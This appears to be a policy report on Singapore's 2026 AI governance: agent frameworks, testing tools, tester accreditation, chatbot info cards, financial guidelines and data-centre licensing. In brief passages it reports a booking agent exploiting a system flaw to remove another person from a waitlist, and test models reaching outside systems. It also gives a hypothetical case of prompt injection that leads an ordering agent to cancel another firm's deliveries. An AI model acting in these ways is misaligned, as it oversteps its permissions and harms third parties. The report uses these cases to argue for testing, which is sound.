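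IMDA concedes that people can't continuously supervise large numbers of agents, and recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action or when an agent behaves unusually. But employees tend to trust a system that has usually been right, and start approving its requests without reading them. In version 1.5, IMDA therefore suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). If an employee at the bank approved 300 phone-number changes in a row at four seconds each, the approvals would offer customers little protection. Short, clear requests help. Tencent's coding agent, another of the case studies, explains complex commands in plain English before asking for permission.

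**Technical controls and testing.** Before launch, the bank tests whether the agent completes tasks, follows bank policy, uses the right tools with the right inputs, and handles errors. IMDA advises repeating the tests many times because an agent may respond differently to the same request. If the agent mishandles one conversation in 200 at random, a test of 100 conversations would miss the fault about 61% of the time (0.995^100), while a test of 1,000 would miss it less than 1% of the time.

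The bank then releases the agent in stages, perhaps to its own staff first. GovTech, the government's technology agency, did this with its coding assistants. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use them, on low-risk systems and without external tools. After launch, the bank logs the agent's actions and sets alerts. If the agent tries to open a forbidden database, the bank might suspend it until someone has investigated.

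**The bank should help users act responsibly.** Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how the bank uses their data, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Employees who work with the agent need training in its typical failures. They also need to keep up their own skills, because the bank will need them when the agent is out of service. If the agent handles every routine enquiry, new staff may never learn to do the work.

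At the end of this process, the bank decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. IMDA sets no maximum error rate, and its framework doesn't require anyone outside the bank to approve the decision. Frontier developers are equally free to choose the thresholds in their safety frameworks, but IMDA's framework gives much more practical detail on the steps leading up to the decision.

The framework is written mainly for organisations that deploy agents, and it places no duty on developers testing their own unreleased models. This limits its use against the most serious incidents of 2026. IMDA warned in January that realistic tests could give agents access too early to tools that affect the real world, and something close to this happened in the summer, when models under test at several laboratories reached outside systems.

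### AI Verify and Project Moonshot

AI Verify is a testing framework with software that companies can use for free. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the framework first came out in 2022 and offers a way to assess a system against 11 internationally recognised principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being.

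A company can use software to test its model for only some of these principles, namely fairness, explainability and robustness. For others, like accountability, it answers questions about its procedures and records the evidence, such as a document naming the person responsible for the system. The results go into a report that the company can show to customers or keep to itself.

If a bank tests a loan approval model and finds that it approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the AI Verify report would record the gap of 15 percentage points. The report wouldn't show whether the gap is unfair, because that depends on why the groups differ and which definition of fairness the bank should use. AI Verify sets no pass mark, and a report doesn't guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias. A company using AI Verify also chooses the test data and answers questions about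 its own procedures, so outsiders who rely on the report are partly trusting the company to be honest.

In 2025 IMDA extended the testing framework to generative AI and mapped it to the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company that has applied one can reuse much of that work for the other. This may matter more to an exporter than any legal status the testing framework has in Singapore.

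Project Moonshot is a set of open-source tools for testing large language models, mainly for bias and harmful content. It combines red-teaming with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with scored answers. Teams can use it before and after they release a product. According to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the foundation has since linked it to the first starter kit, which sets out five main risks of language-model applications, suitable tests for each and ways to interpret the results.

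Testing only an agent's final answers is not enough. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave an example in October when launching the second kit. An agent in Australia that had been asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test of the result alone might have passed it. The new kit also covers how an agent reached its result, including the tools it used, the information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). IMDA consulted more than 20 firms, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Singtel.

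### Accrediting the testers

Self-testing leaves a customer with only the company's word. In *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Singapore's minister for digital development and information contrasted a company's claim that its agent is safe with having "someone attest to the safety of it". But businesses that wanted an outside tester had no easy way to tell a good one from a bad one.

Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, with a launch planned by the third quarter. The foundation launched it two weeks late, on 14 October, and accredited five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had expressed interest in May, as had Advai and Ernst & Young, which were not in the first group.

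The foundation checks a firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity, and charges no fee. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that accreditation lasts 12 months and covers only the kinds of testing in which the firm has shown competence.

It applies to the tester and doesn't certify the AI system. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists what a test by an accredited firm leaves out:

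- risks that emerge later or fall outside the agreed scope;
- problems that arise when a company connects the system to other software or uses it in a different setting;
- any change to the system after the test.

If the bank's supplier replaced the underlying model a month after a successful test, the result would no longer apply to the agent customers were using. The bank would have to pay for another test or accept the uncertainty.

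The programme partly answers a question the White House accord left open in September about who is qualified to check an AI company's work. It doesn't settle whether the checker is independent. The criteria the foundation published before the launch don't mention conflicts of interest. The firms also test applications and their safeguards, whereas the accord calls for auditors who can assess a frontier developer's control of its own models.

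Competence is also hard to judge because nobody agrees on what a good test looks like. Vulcan's co-founder, Alex Leung, told The Straits Times that many testers just run publicly available questions or generic attacks against a client's system. He thinks a proper test has to fit the particular product, its data and its connected tools. Vulcan sells such tests, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the gym booking supports it, because no generic list of harmful questions would have revealed that an agent would remove someone from a waiting list.

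Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the aim is to produce results that others can reproduce and compare. At present, two firms could test the same chatbot with different questions and scoring rules and reach opposite conclusions. If other countries wrote the finished standard into their laws, Singapore would influence binding rules abroad without having passed its own.

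### The chatbot info card

In July 2026 IMDA published its voluntary *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* for organisations that offer chatbots to the public. According to the guidelines, users can already find out a good deal about a chatbot, but the information is scattered across terms of service, privacy policies and marketing pages, and is often too technical or too simple. IMDA wants each chatbot to have an "info card" that puts the essential facts in one place, in plain language.

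The card answers four questions. The third column shows what the hypothetical bank might write.

| Question | What the card can cover | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| What can I use it for? | Abilities, limits and prohibited uses | "It can freeze your card. It cannot give investment advice." |
| How reliable and safe is it? | Risks, safeguards and precautions | "It sometimes misstates fees. Check your statement before you complain or pay." |
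| What happens to my data? | Collection, sharing, use in training and ways to opt out | "We keep chats for two years and don't use them to train AI." |
| How do I report a problem? | Contact details and what happens next | "Tap 'Report' and an employee will reply within two working days." |

IMDA strongly encourages at least one substantive statement under each question. "We take safety seriously" would not count, but a warning to check the chatbot's answers before an important decision would. Users should see a short safety statement and a link to the card the first time they open the chatbot, and be able to reach the card easily afterwards. The organisation should publish the card by launch, even for a trial version, and update it when the chatbot's abilities or risks change significantly.

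The minimum is low enough that a company could meet it with four careful sentences. The company doesn't have to publish test scores, reveal trade secrets or security details, or vouch for facts about the underlying model that it can't verify. Each exception is reasonable on its own, but together they let a company leave out the evidence that its safeguards work. IMDA suggests that companies explain how they know their safeguards work, but doesn't include this in the minimum.

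Even a short card gives outsiders a way to check a company's conduct, and IMDA hopes that the public will hold companies to "their own publicly stated commitments". For example, a bank that promised a reply within two working days but took three weeks would have contradicted a statement that every customer could read. Publishing a promise makes it more likely that someone will notice if it is broken, although a company that is caught mainly risks damage to its reputation.

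Teo compared the card to a medicine label, which tells patients what they need to know to use a product safely and leaves out the scientific detail. The comparison slightly overstates the safeguards behind the card, because a medicine normally needs a regulator's approval before it can be sold, and its label is compulsory.

Reports differ on how much companies have promised. Techgoondu's *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* (2026) says that Google, Meta, the banks DBS and OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe have committed to issue cards within 12 months. The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display 'info cards'* (2026) cites IMDA as saying that these organisations intend to use the guidelines "as a reference" over the next six to 12 months, which they could do without publishing a card. IMDA's version is safer to rely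 on because IMDA dealt with the companies.

The guidelines may carry more weight in some industries than their voluntary status suggests. The Ministry of Health and the Monetary Authority of Singapore both support them, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026). Banks have good reason to take notice because the Monetary Authority supervises them. IMDA also invites sector regulators to build on the guidelines.

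### The government's reasons

IMDA's chatbot guidelines give two reasons for leaving the details to companies. The first is that "deployers know their own applications and users best", so they should judge what to disclose. The second is that "setting universal safety thresholds may be impractical", because risks vary so much between uses. For example, a chatbot that tracks airline luggage probably needs different limits from one that befriends lonely teenagers.

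The first reason is the common argument that companies know their products best, but they may prefer not to disclose the faults they know about. The second is a good argument against a single threshold for all products, but a weaker one against tiers, which the EU, South Korea and Vietnam use because risks vary. The better defence of Singapore's choice is that all three have struggled to say in advance which products belong in which tier, while IMDA could rewrite its agent framework four months after publishing it.

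The government also thinks that safety helps the economy. "Innovation thrives on trust," the chatbot guidelines begin, and Ng said the October measures were meant to help organisations "adopt AI with greater confidence". To encourage adoption, the government will also let businesses claim a 400% tax deduction on qualifying AI spending in 2027 and 2028, capped at S$50,000 (about US$39,600) a year, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's agentic AI framework*. If safety attracts customers, companies have a reason to test their agents, so the government needs to supply good tests more than penalties. This reasoning is strongest where customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, and weaker where the harm falls on someone else, like the person who lost a place in the gym class.

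Officials expect firm criteria to follow the guidance. Teo has said that "eventually we will need standards" for agents, to define what is good enough and assure users that a product meets it, but that this work is at a very early stage.

### Evidence of use

The published figures mostly count participants. In the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations that used generative AI, from ten industries including finance and healthcare, according to TechNode Global. They then launched the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which connects companies that use AI with testers. The pilot, the five accredited testers and the organisations named in July show that companies are willing to take part. The numbers are small for an economy with thousands of firms that could use AI, though the tests were meant to develop methods, not to cover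 the market.

The case studies show what some companies do in practice, and a few are specific enough to copy. But the companies supplied them in response to IMDA's request for examples of good practice. A company whose agent had failed despite following the framework would have had little reason to volunteer, so the collection can't show how often the advice works. It also doesn't show what the companies would have done without the framework. Tencent and Workday sell AI products around the world and would need access controls and user notices anyway.

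None of this evidence is comparable to the scoring of the White House commitments, in which Wang and colleagues checked sixteen companies against the same 30 indicators. The figures on Singapore come largely from IMDA, its subsidiary and the firms that took part. They don't cover how many companies follow the frameworks, how many AI Verify reports customers have seen, or whether tested systems cause fewer accidents. It would also be difficult for outsiders to score companies against the frameworks, because most of the advice concerns internal matters such as permissions and approvals.

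The info card is the exception, since its minimum breaks down into seven yes-or-no checks that anyone with a phone could carry out. Four check for a substantive statement under each of the card's four questions. The other three check for a safety statement at first use, a link to the card beside that statement, and easy access to the card afterwards. For the six organisations named in July, with one chatbot each, that makes 42 checks. The organisations gave themselves until July 2027.

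## What Singapore makes compulsory and how far it is an exception

Most of the law that binds companies using AI in Singapore isn't specific to AI. Josephine Teo said in May 2024 that the country was "not starting at ground zero", since existing law already covered many of the harms AI can cause. Lim, in *Assurance as Infrastructure*, calls that law the "enforced floor". When it doesn't cover a new harm, Parliament tends to pass a short statute about that harm alone.

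### The laws that already apply

Among Singapore's binding rules, data protection law covers the most AI systems. The Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 applies to personal data from training a model to running it. Yee (2026), in *Singapore's Digital & AI Governance*, calls the Act the main source of binding duties for AI that handles such data. In March 2024 the Personal Data Protection Commission published advisory guidelines on AI that makes recommendations or decisions. A company may train on personal data if people consent, or without consent under exceptions such as research and business improvement. When it uses AI on consumers, it should explain how the feature works and how it affects them. It remains accountable for the data even if a supplier runs the system.

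The guidelines aren't law, but they explain how the commission interprets a statute it can enforce. The commission has published enforcement decisions since 2016, and it imposed penalties totalling S$1 million after hackers stole patient records from the public healthcare group SingHealth. That case shows that the commission will punish a large institution, but it didn't involve AI, so it gives little indication of how the commission would handle a faulty model.

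The Online Criminal Harms Act lets the authorities issue directives to online platforms. They issued the first directive of its kind to Meta in September 2025 over impersonation scams, and three more to Meta, Apple and Google by early 2026, according to Lim. The Act is about crime, and a platform's duty is the same whether the scammer used a deepfake or an old photograph.

Parliament has also legislated where existing law fell short. In late 2024 it took about five weeks to ban deepfakes of election candidates, which laws on online falsehoods did not clearly cover. The ban applies only to election advertising, so it does not cover a fake video of a business rival. The Protection from Scams Act of 2025 lets police order banks to restrict a person's accounts for a limited time if they have reason to think the person is about to pay a scammer.

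The Health Sciences Authority already regulates medical software. Yeong (2025) notes in *How Singapore is charting its path amid AI regulatory fragmentation* that it has issued guidelines on how its rules for software devices apply to AI. The authority also lets selected public healthcare institutions skip licensing and registration for AI software they develop themselves, if clinicians oversee it and the institution notifies the authority before using it. This exemption implies that the ordinary rules are compulsory.

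Some legal changes have helped AI developers. For example, Singapore amended its Copyright Act to clarify when they can train models on copyrighted works. Developers must have obtained the works lawfully.

### Are the financial guidelines mandatory?

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk that apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI. Readers disagree about how binding the guidelines are. *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, by the law firm Linklaters, described the 2025 draft as containing "detailed controls which FIs [financial institutions] must adopt". *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, the Straits Times report on the final version, referred to "rules".

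MAS's own description is milder. When it published the draft in *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), it said the guidelines would "set out MAS' supervisory expectations". Under MAS's classification of its documents, notices bind the institutions they address, while guidelines describe principles or best practice. An institution that departs from guidelines commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, so the AI guidelines are not mandatory.

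Banks still can't safely ignore the guidelines, because how well an institution follows them may affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk. MAS can also require extra measures from an institution that follows them poorly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, which discusses MAS's guidelines on outsourcing and technology. MAS also has binding powers over the same institutions, and in July 2025 it imposed S$27.45 million in penalties on nine of them for weak controls against money laundering. In the inequality for when a promise is worth keeping, the legal penalty for departing from the guidelines is zero, but a supervisor that examines a bank regularly has a good chance of noticing a departure.

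The guidelines are loosely tiered. An institution that uses AI only to proofread emails, summarise internal meetings or design marketing material needs little more than a basic policy, such as a ban on entering client information. AI that decides on loans or insurance needs much stricter controls, including attention to bias. For uses in between, the institution judges how much harm poor performance could do and how independently the system acts. It should keep an inventory of its AI, recording approved uses and who is accountable.

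The most important expectation for the hypothetical bank whose agent handles customers' requests is that it remains accountable for the agent even if another company built it. If the bank can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The expectations on governance, inventories and risk assessment start in October 2027, and those on testing, monitoring and human control start a year later. A bank that launched an agent in late 2026 would therefore have almost two years before the later expectations applied to it. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents.

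### The Digital Infrastructure Bill

Parliament passed a binding, tiered law on the day MAS issued its guidelines. The Digital Infrastructure Bill requires large data centres and cloud companies to hold licences from IMDA, and every member of parliament who took part in the debate supported it. It creates two licences:

- **A data centre licence**, for operators of any data centre whose computing equipment needs at least 3 megawatts (MW), about the power demand of a large suburban mall. They must meet energy-efficiency requirements.
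- **A foundational digital infrastructure licence**, for data centres of at least 10 MW that serve outside customers, and for cloud companies that rent out computing or software platforms and earn at least S$100 million (US$78.2 million) a year from users in Singapore, averaged over three years. They must protect their services against attacks and accidents, plan for recovery from disasters, and report certain cyber incidents and outages to IMDA.

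The maximum penalty for most breaches is S$1 million or 10% of the company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*. The percentage is higher than the fixed sum when that turnover exceeds S$10 million. The table applies these figures to four hypothetical companies.

| Company | Licences needed | Maximum penalty for most breaches |
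|---|---|---|
| Data centre of 2 MW | None | None |
| Data centre of 5 MW, turnover of S$6m | Data centre | S$1m |
| Data centre of 12 MW that rents space to other firms, turnover of S$80m | Both | S$8m |
| Cloud company with no data centre of its own, local revenue of S$60m, S$100m and S$170m in three successive years | Foundational infrastructure, because the average is S$110m | S$17m |

These penalties are much larger than South Korea's maximum of about $20,000 for breaches of its AI act. But a global cloud company's penalty is based only on its Singapore turnover, whereas the EU's AI Act counts worldwide turnover.

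Under the *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2026), IMDA can also suspend or revoke a data centre licence, issue codes of practice and give directions. The government can write an operator's promises of jobs or investment into its licence. An operator that won scarce capacity by making such promises could then face enforcement for breaking them, so a voluntary commitment would become binding.

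The government expects the law to take effect in 2027 and plans to publish the detailed requirements that year, Lianhe Zaobao's *大型数码基础设施拟纳入执照监管 提高安全韧性* reports. Companies will then have six months to apply for a licence, but officials haven't said how long older sites will have to become more efficient, according to The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback, pledges to streamline implementation*.

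The efficiency rule will use a ratio called power usage effectiveness, which divides a site's total electricity use by the amount its computing equipment uses. A perfect score is 1. Operators that won capacity in 2023 had to reach 1.3, and those that the government selected in August 2026 had to reach 1.25. A site with 10 MW of computing equipment would draw 13 MW from the grid at 1.3 and 12.5 MW at 1.25. The government hasn't decided what the law will require.

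Press reports differ slightly on who is covered. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* says that about two-thirds of Singapore's 70 or so data centres will need the foundational licence. CNA's *Proposed licensing regimes to beef up security, sustainability of Singapore's data centres* says the ministry's estimate was for both regimes together, so the number that need the stricter licence is probably smaller.

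### Why the law covers data centres and not models

In October 2023 a cooling failure at a data centre stopped customers of two banks from completing more than 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions. The government first raised the idea for the Bill in March 2024, after this and other outages. The Straits Times' *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m* explains that Singapore's Cybersecurity Act dealt with attacks on such sites, but no statute dealt with fires, power cuts and other failures. According to Rajah & Tann's *Public Consultation on Digital Infrastructure Bill*, a service counts as major if its loss would probably cause widespread disruption to businesses or organisations in Singapore and the Bill's schedule lists it.

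So the thresholds measure how many people would suffer if the service stopped, regardless of what a model can do. Suppose that an A100 chip, with its share of the server, draws 800 watts. A 10 MW data centre could run 12,500 of them. At the chips' peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, they would perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 30 days. Under this law, the operator would need a plan for a fire in the building, but nobody would have to test a model trained there, even if the EU would regulate it at its highest tier for models.

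Extending the licence to models would be awkward. Many data centres supply a room, power, cooling and a network connection to customers who own and manage their own servers. The operators of these centres cannot see what a customer is training and have no expertise in testing it. Any duty to test would have to fall on the customer, or perhaps on the cloud company that rents out the computing power.

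The Bill does show how guidance turns into law in Singapore. The licence requirements will draw on advisory guidelines that the government published in February 2025 on flood protection, malware and records of who had access to cloud systems. Parliament made the subject compulsory about twenty months later, which gave companies time to adopt the measures and to object to particular ones. Officials also agreed to accept existing audits and certificates as evidence where they can. Lim sees the same logic in the AI tools, which let regulators find out what works before they decide what to require. But the pressure for a data centre law came from an outage that millions of people could notice, and people may not notice when a model is unfair.

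### How much of an exception Singapore is

Whether Singapore is an exception depends on the duty, as the spread of binding rules did.

| Duty | Position in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Disclosing AI or labelling its output | Voluntary for most services, through the chatbot info card |
| Avoiding banned uses or content | Binding in narrow areas, such as deepfakes of election candidates |
| Assessing the severe risks of the most capable models | No specific duty |
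| Reporting serious incidents caused by AI | No general duty; licensed infrastructure companies will report cyber incidents and outages |
| Managing risk in uses such as hiring and credit | Expected of financial institutions but not binding; medical software has binding rules |
| Submitting a frontier model to outside testers before release | No duty |

Singapore is most clearly an exception on the first duty, which several of its Asian neighbours have made binding. On the last duty, it is in the same position as everyone else. On severe risks, it differs from California, the EU and South Korea, but not from Britain, Canada or Australia. Yeong, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, groups Singapore with Britain and the US federal government, all of which use technical standards and clarify how older laws apply.

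Japan and India also rely largely on soft law, even though Japan has an AI act. Singapore looks more exceptional beside South Korea and Vietnam than beside most countries that have decided against a general law.

### Why Singapore has no general AI law

One explanation is Lim's argument that a small, open economy can't change how companies build frontier models through its own statutes. That seems right for duties on training, because a developer that disliked them could leave Singapore out of a launch and lose little. It doesn't explain well why there are no rules on using AI, because a bank or employer in Singapore couldn't escape them so easily. The small market also didn't stop the authorities from giving orders to Meta, Apple and Google.

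The wish to attract AI companies is a second explanation, and Yeong lists competitiveness among the aims of the Singaporean approach. But the government doesn't treat binding rules in themselves as a deterrent. It defended the data centre Bill by calling "predictable and credible rules" part of what Singapore offers investors. When some members of parliament worried that the Bill would send investment to regional rivals, Tan Kiat How, the minister in charge of it, replied that more than 20 applicants had competed for capacity in the latest round. Data centre operators want Singapore's limited land and power, so the state can set conditions. An AI software company needs much less of either and could move more easily, so the state has less bargaining power over it. The explanation therefore works better for software than for infrastructure.

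Singapore's regulators also have strong powers already. MAS can examine a bank's AI without an AI statute, and the data protection commission can punish misuse of personal data. But the EU already had strict privacy law and financial supervisors too, and it still passed the AI Act. Singapore seems to differ in how quickly it can add a law. A government that can ban a kind of deepfake in five weeks loses less by waiting until it understands the problem than one that needs several years to legislate. This is probably the best of the explanations, though it applies only to harms that people notice in time. Lim concedes that the system moves fastest on the harms most visible to citizens, such as scams.

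The last explanation, that Singapore has no frontier developer to license, accounts for the lack of a law like California's, since California has several frontier laboratories and had obvious reasons to pass one. But Vietnam has no such developer either, and it passed a law on how AI is used. South Korea set duties for frontier models before any Korean model was large enough to trigger them. A government can also impose duties on the sale of a model, as the EU does, wherever the developer is based.

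Yeong defends the approach on grounds that aren't specific to Singapore. Yeong argues that no country has yet found a way of regulating AI that clearly works, and that common technical standards would cut costs for firms that face conflicting laws. Yeong also argues that China could regulate quickly because its rules had narrow targets. But Yeong recognises that voluntary codes elsewhere are giving way to mandatory duties, and supports targeted legislation where existing law isn't enough.

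### Harm that no existing law covers

The most serious criticism concerns people whom AI harms in a way that no particular law anticipates. Lim broadly supports the Singaporean model but describes this gap. Most AI harms arise where a bank, clinic or employer uses a system, and a regulator can hold that organisation responsible. But a fault in a foreign model, or a cyberattack from abroad that used one, may involve no organisation in Singapore. Testing by local companies can't prevent such harm, which Lim would leave to the security agencies or future legislation.

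The gap also exists within Singapore. Suppose a fake message tricks a small wholesaler's AI ordering agent into cancelling another firm's deliveries. The messages contain no personal data, neither firm is a bank, and nobody has committed a fraud that a platform could have blocked. The firm that lost its deliveries would have to sue under ordinary contract or negligence law. It would first have to work out whether the wholesaler, the agent's seller or the model's developer was at fault. The wholesaler's failure to follow IMDA's agent framework might help as evidence of carelessness.

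If a bank uses a biased model to reject a loan application, the customer may never learn that the model was at fault. MAS expects banks to control such bias, but its guidelines aren't written as rights for customers. If MAS responds, it will deal with the bank. From 2027, by contrast, Colorado will require businesses to explain unfavourable automated lending decisions and allow an appeal.

A general AI law wouldn't necessarily solve this. South Korea's act, for instance, mainly protects the businesses that buy AI systems. Vietnam's rule of compensation without fault for high-risk systems is the clearest remedy among the Asian laws. Singapore could adopt a similar rule without tiers, conformity assessments or an AI regulator. Legislating quickly after harm occurs is a weaker substitute, since a new statute normally doesn't help people who have already been harmed.

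### What ministers said in late 2026

Lim wrote in August 2026 that Singapore had no immediate plans for a general AI law and was still monitoring whether it needed one. Three statements over the next three months suggested that officials expected more rules eventually.

Teo made the first in a LinkedIn post on 17 September, while American AI executives were asking for more government oversight. She compared AI with civil aviation, where passengers expect to arrive safely because "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations" protect them. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) presented this as a proposal for regulation, and the comparison implies binding rules, since airlines can't choose whether to follow theirs. But Teo also said that safeguards for AI were still taking shape and needed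 more research and testing. She promised to keep testing, strengthen the state's ability to evaluate advanced models and give organisations practical guidance, but did not promise a bill, a licensing system or a date.

Later that month the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that countries need common rules and testing standards for AI, and potentially a new international institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). This fits Lim's point about small economies, because international rules could reach developers that a Singaporean statute can't. But a call for common rules doesn't commit Singapore to pass its own first, and an agreement among small states wouldn't bind the countries where the frontier developers are based.

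The third statement dealt with AI agents and was the most specific. On 4 November Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed a national registry in which anyone could check an agent's identity and what it has permission to do. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, replied that the government supported the aims. She said that people need to know who an agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), she pointed to work that had already started:

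- MAS is developing a system with financial institutions and AI firms that checks an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and keeps a record.
- IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's system of domain names could identify agents.
- GovTech is building an internal registry of the agents that public agencies use and the officers responsible for them.

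Lau did not agree to the national registry, but the government will assess whether one "may eventually be needed". She ended by saying that someone should always answer for an agent, which is the principle the wholesaler's victim would want a court to apply. She announced no law to make this principle a rule of liability, and a registry alone would only help a victim find out whom to sue.

Lau also said that Singapore would use its turn as chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2027 to promote international standards and common testing tools for agents. A regional digital economy agreement, due to be signed in late 2026, could help companies get their test results recognised across borders if the final text covers AI testing. Its provisions on AI cooperation are non-binding.
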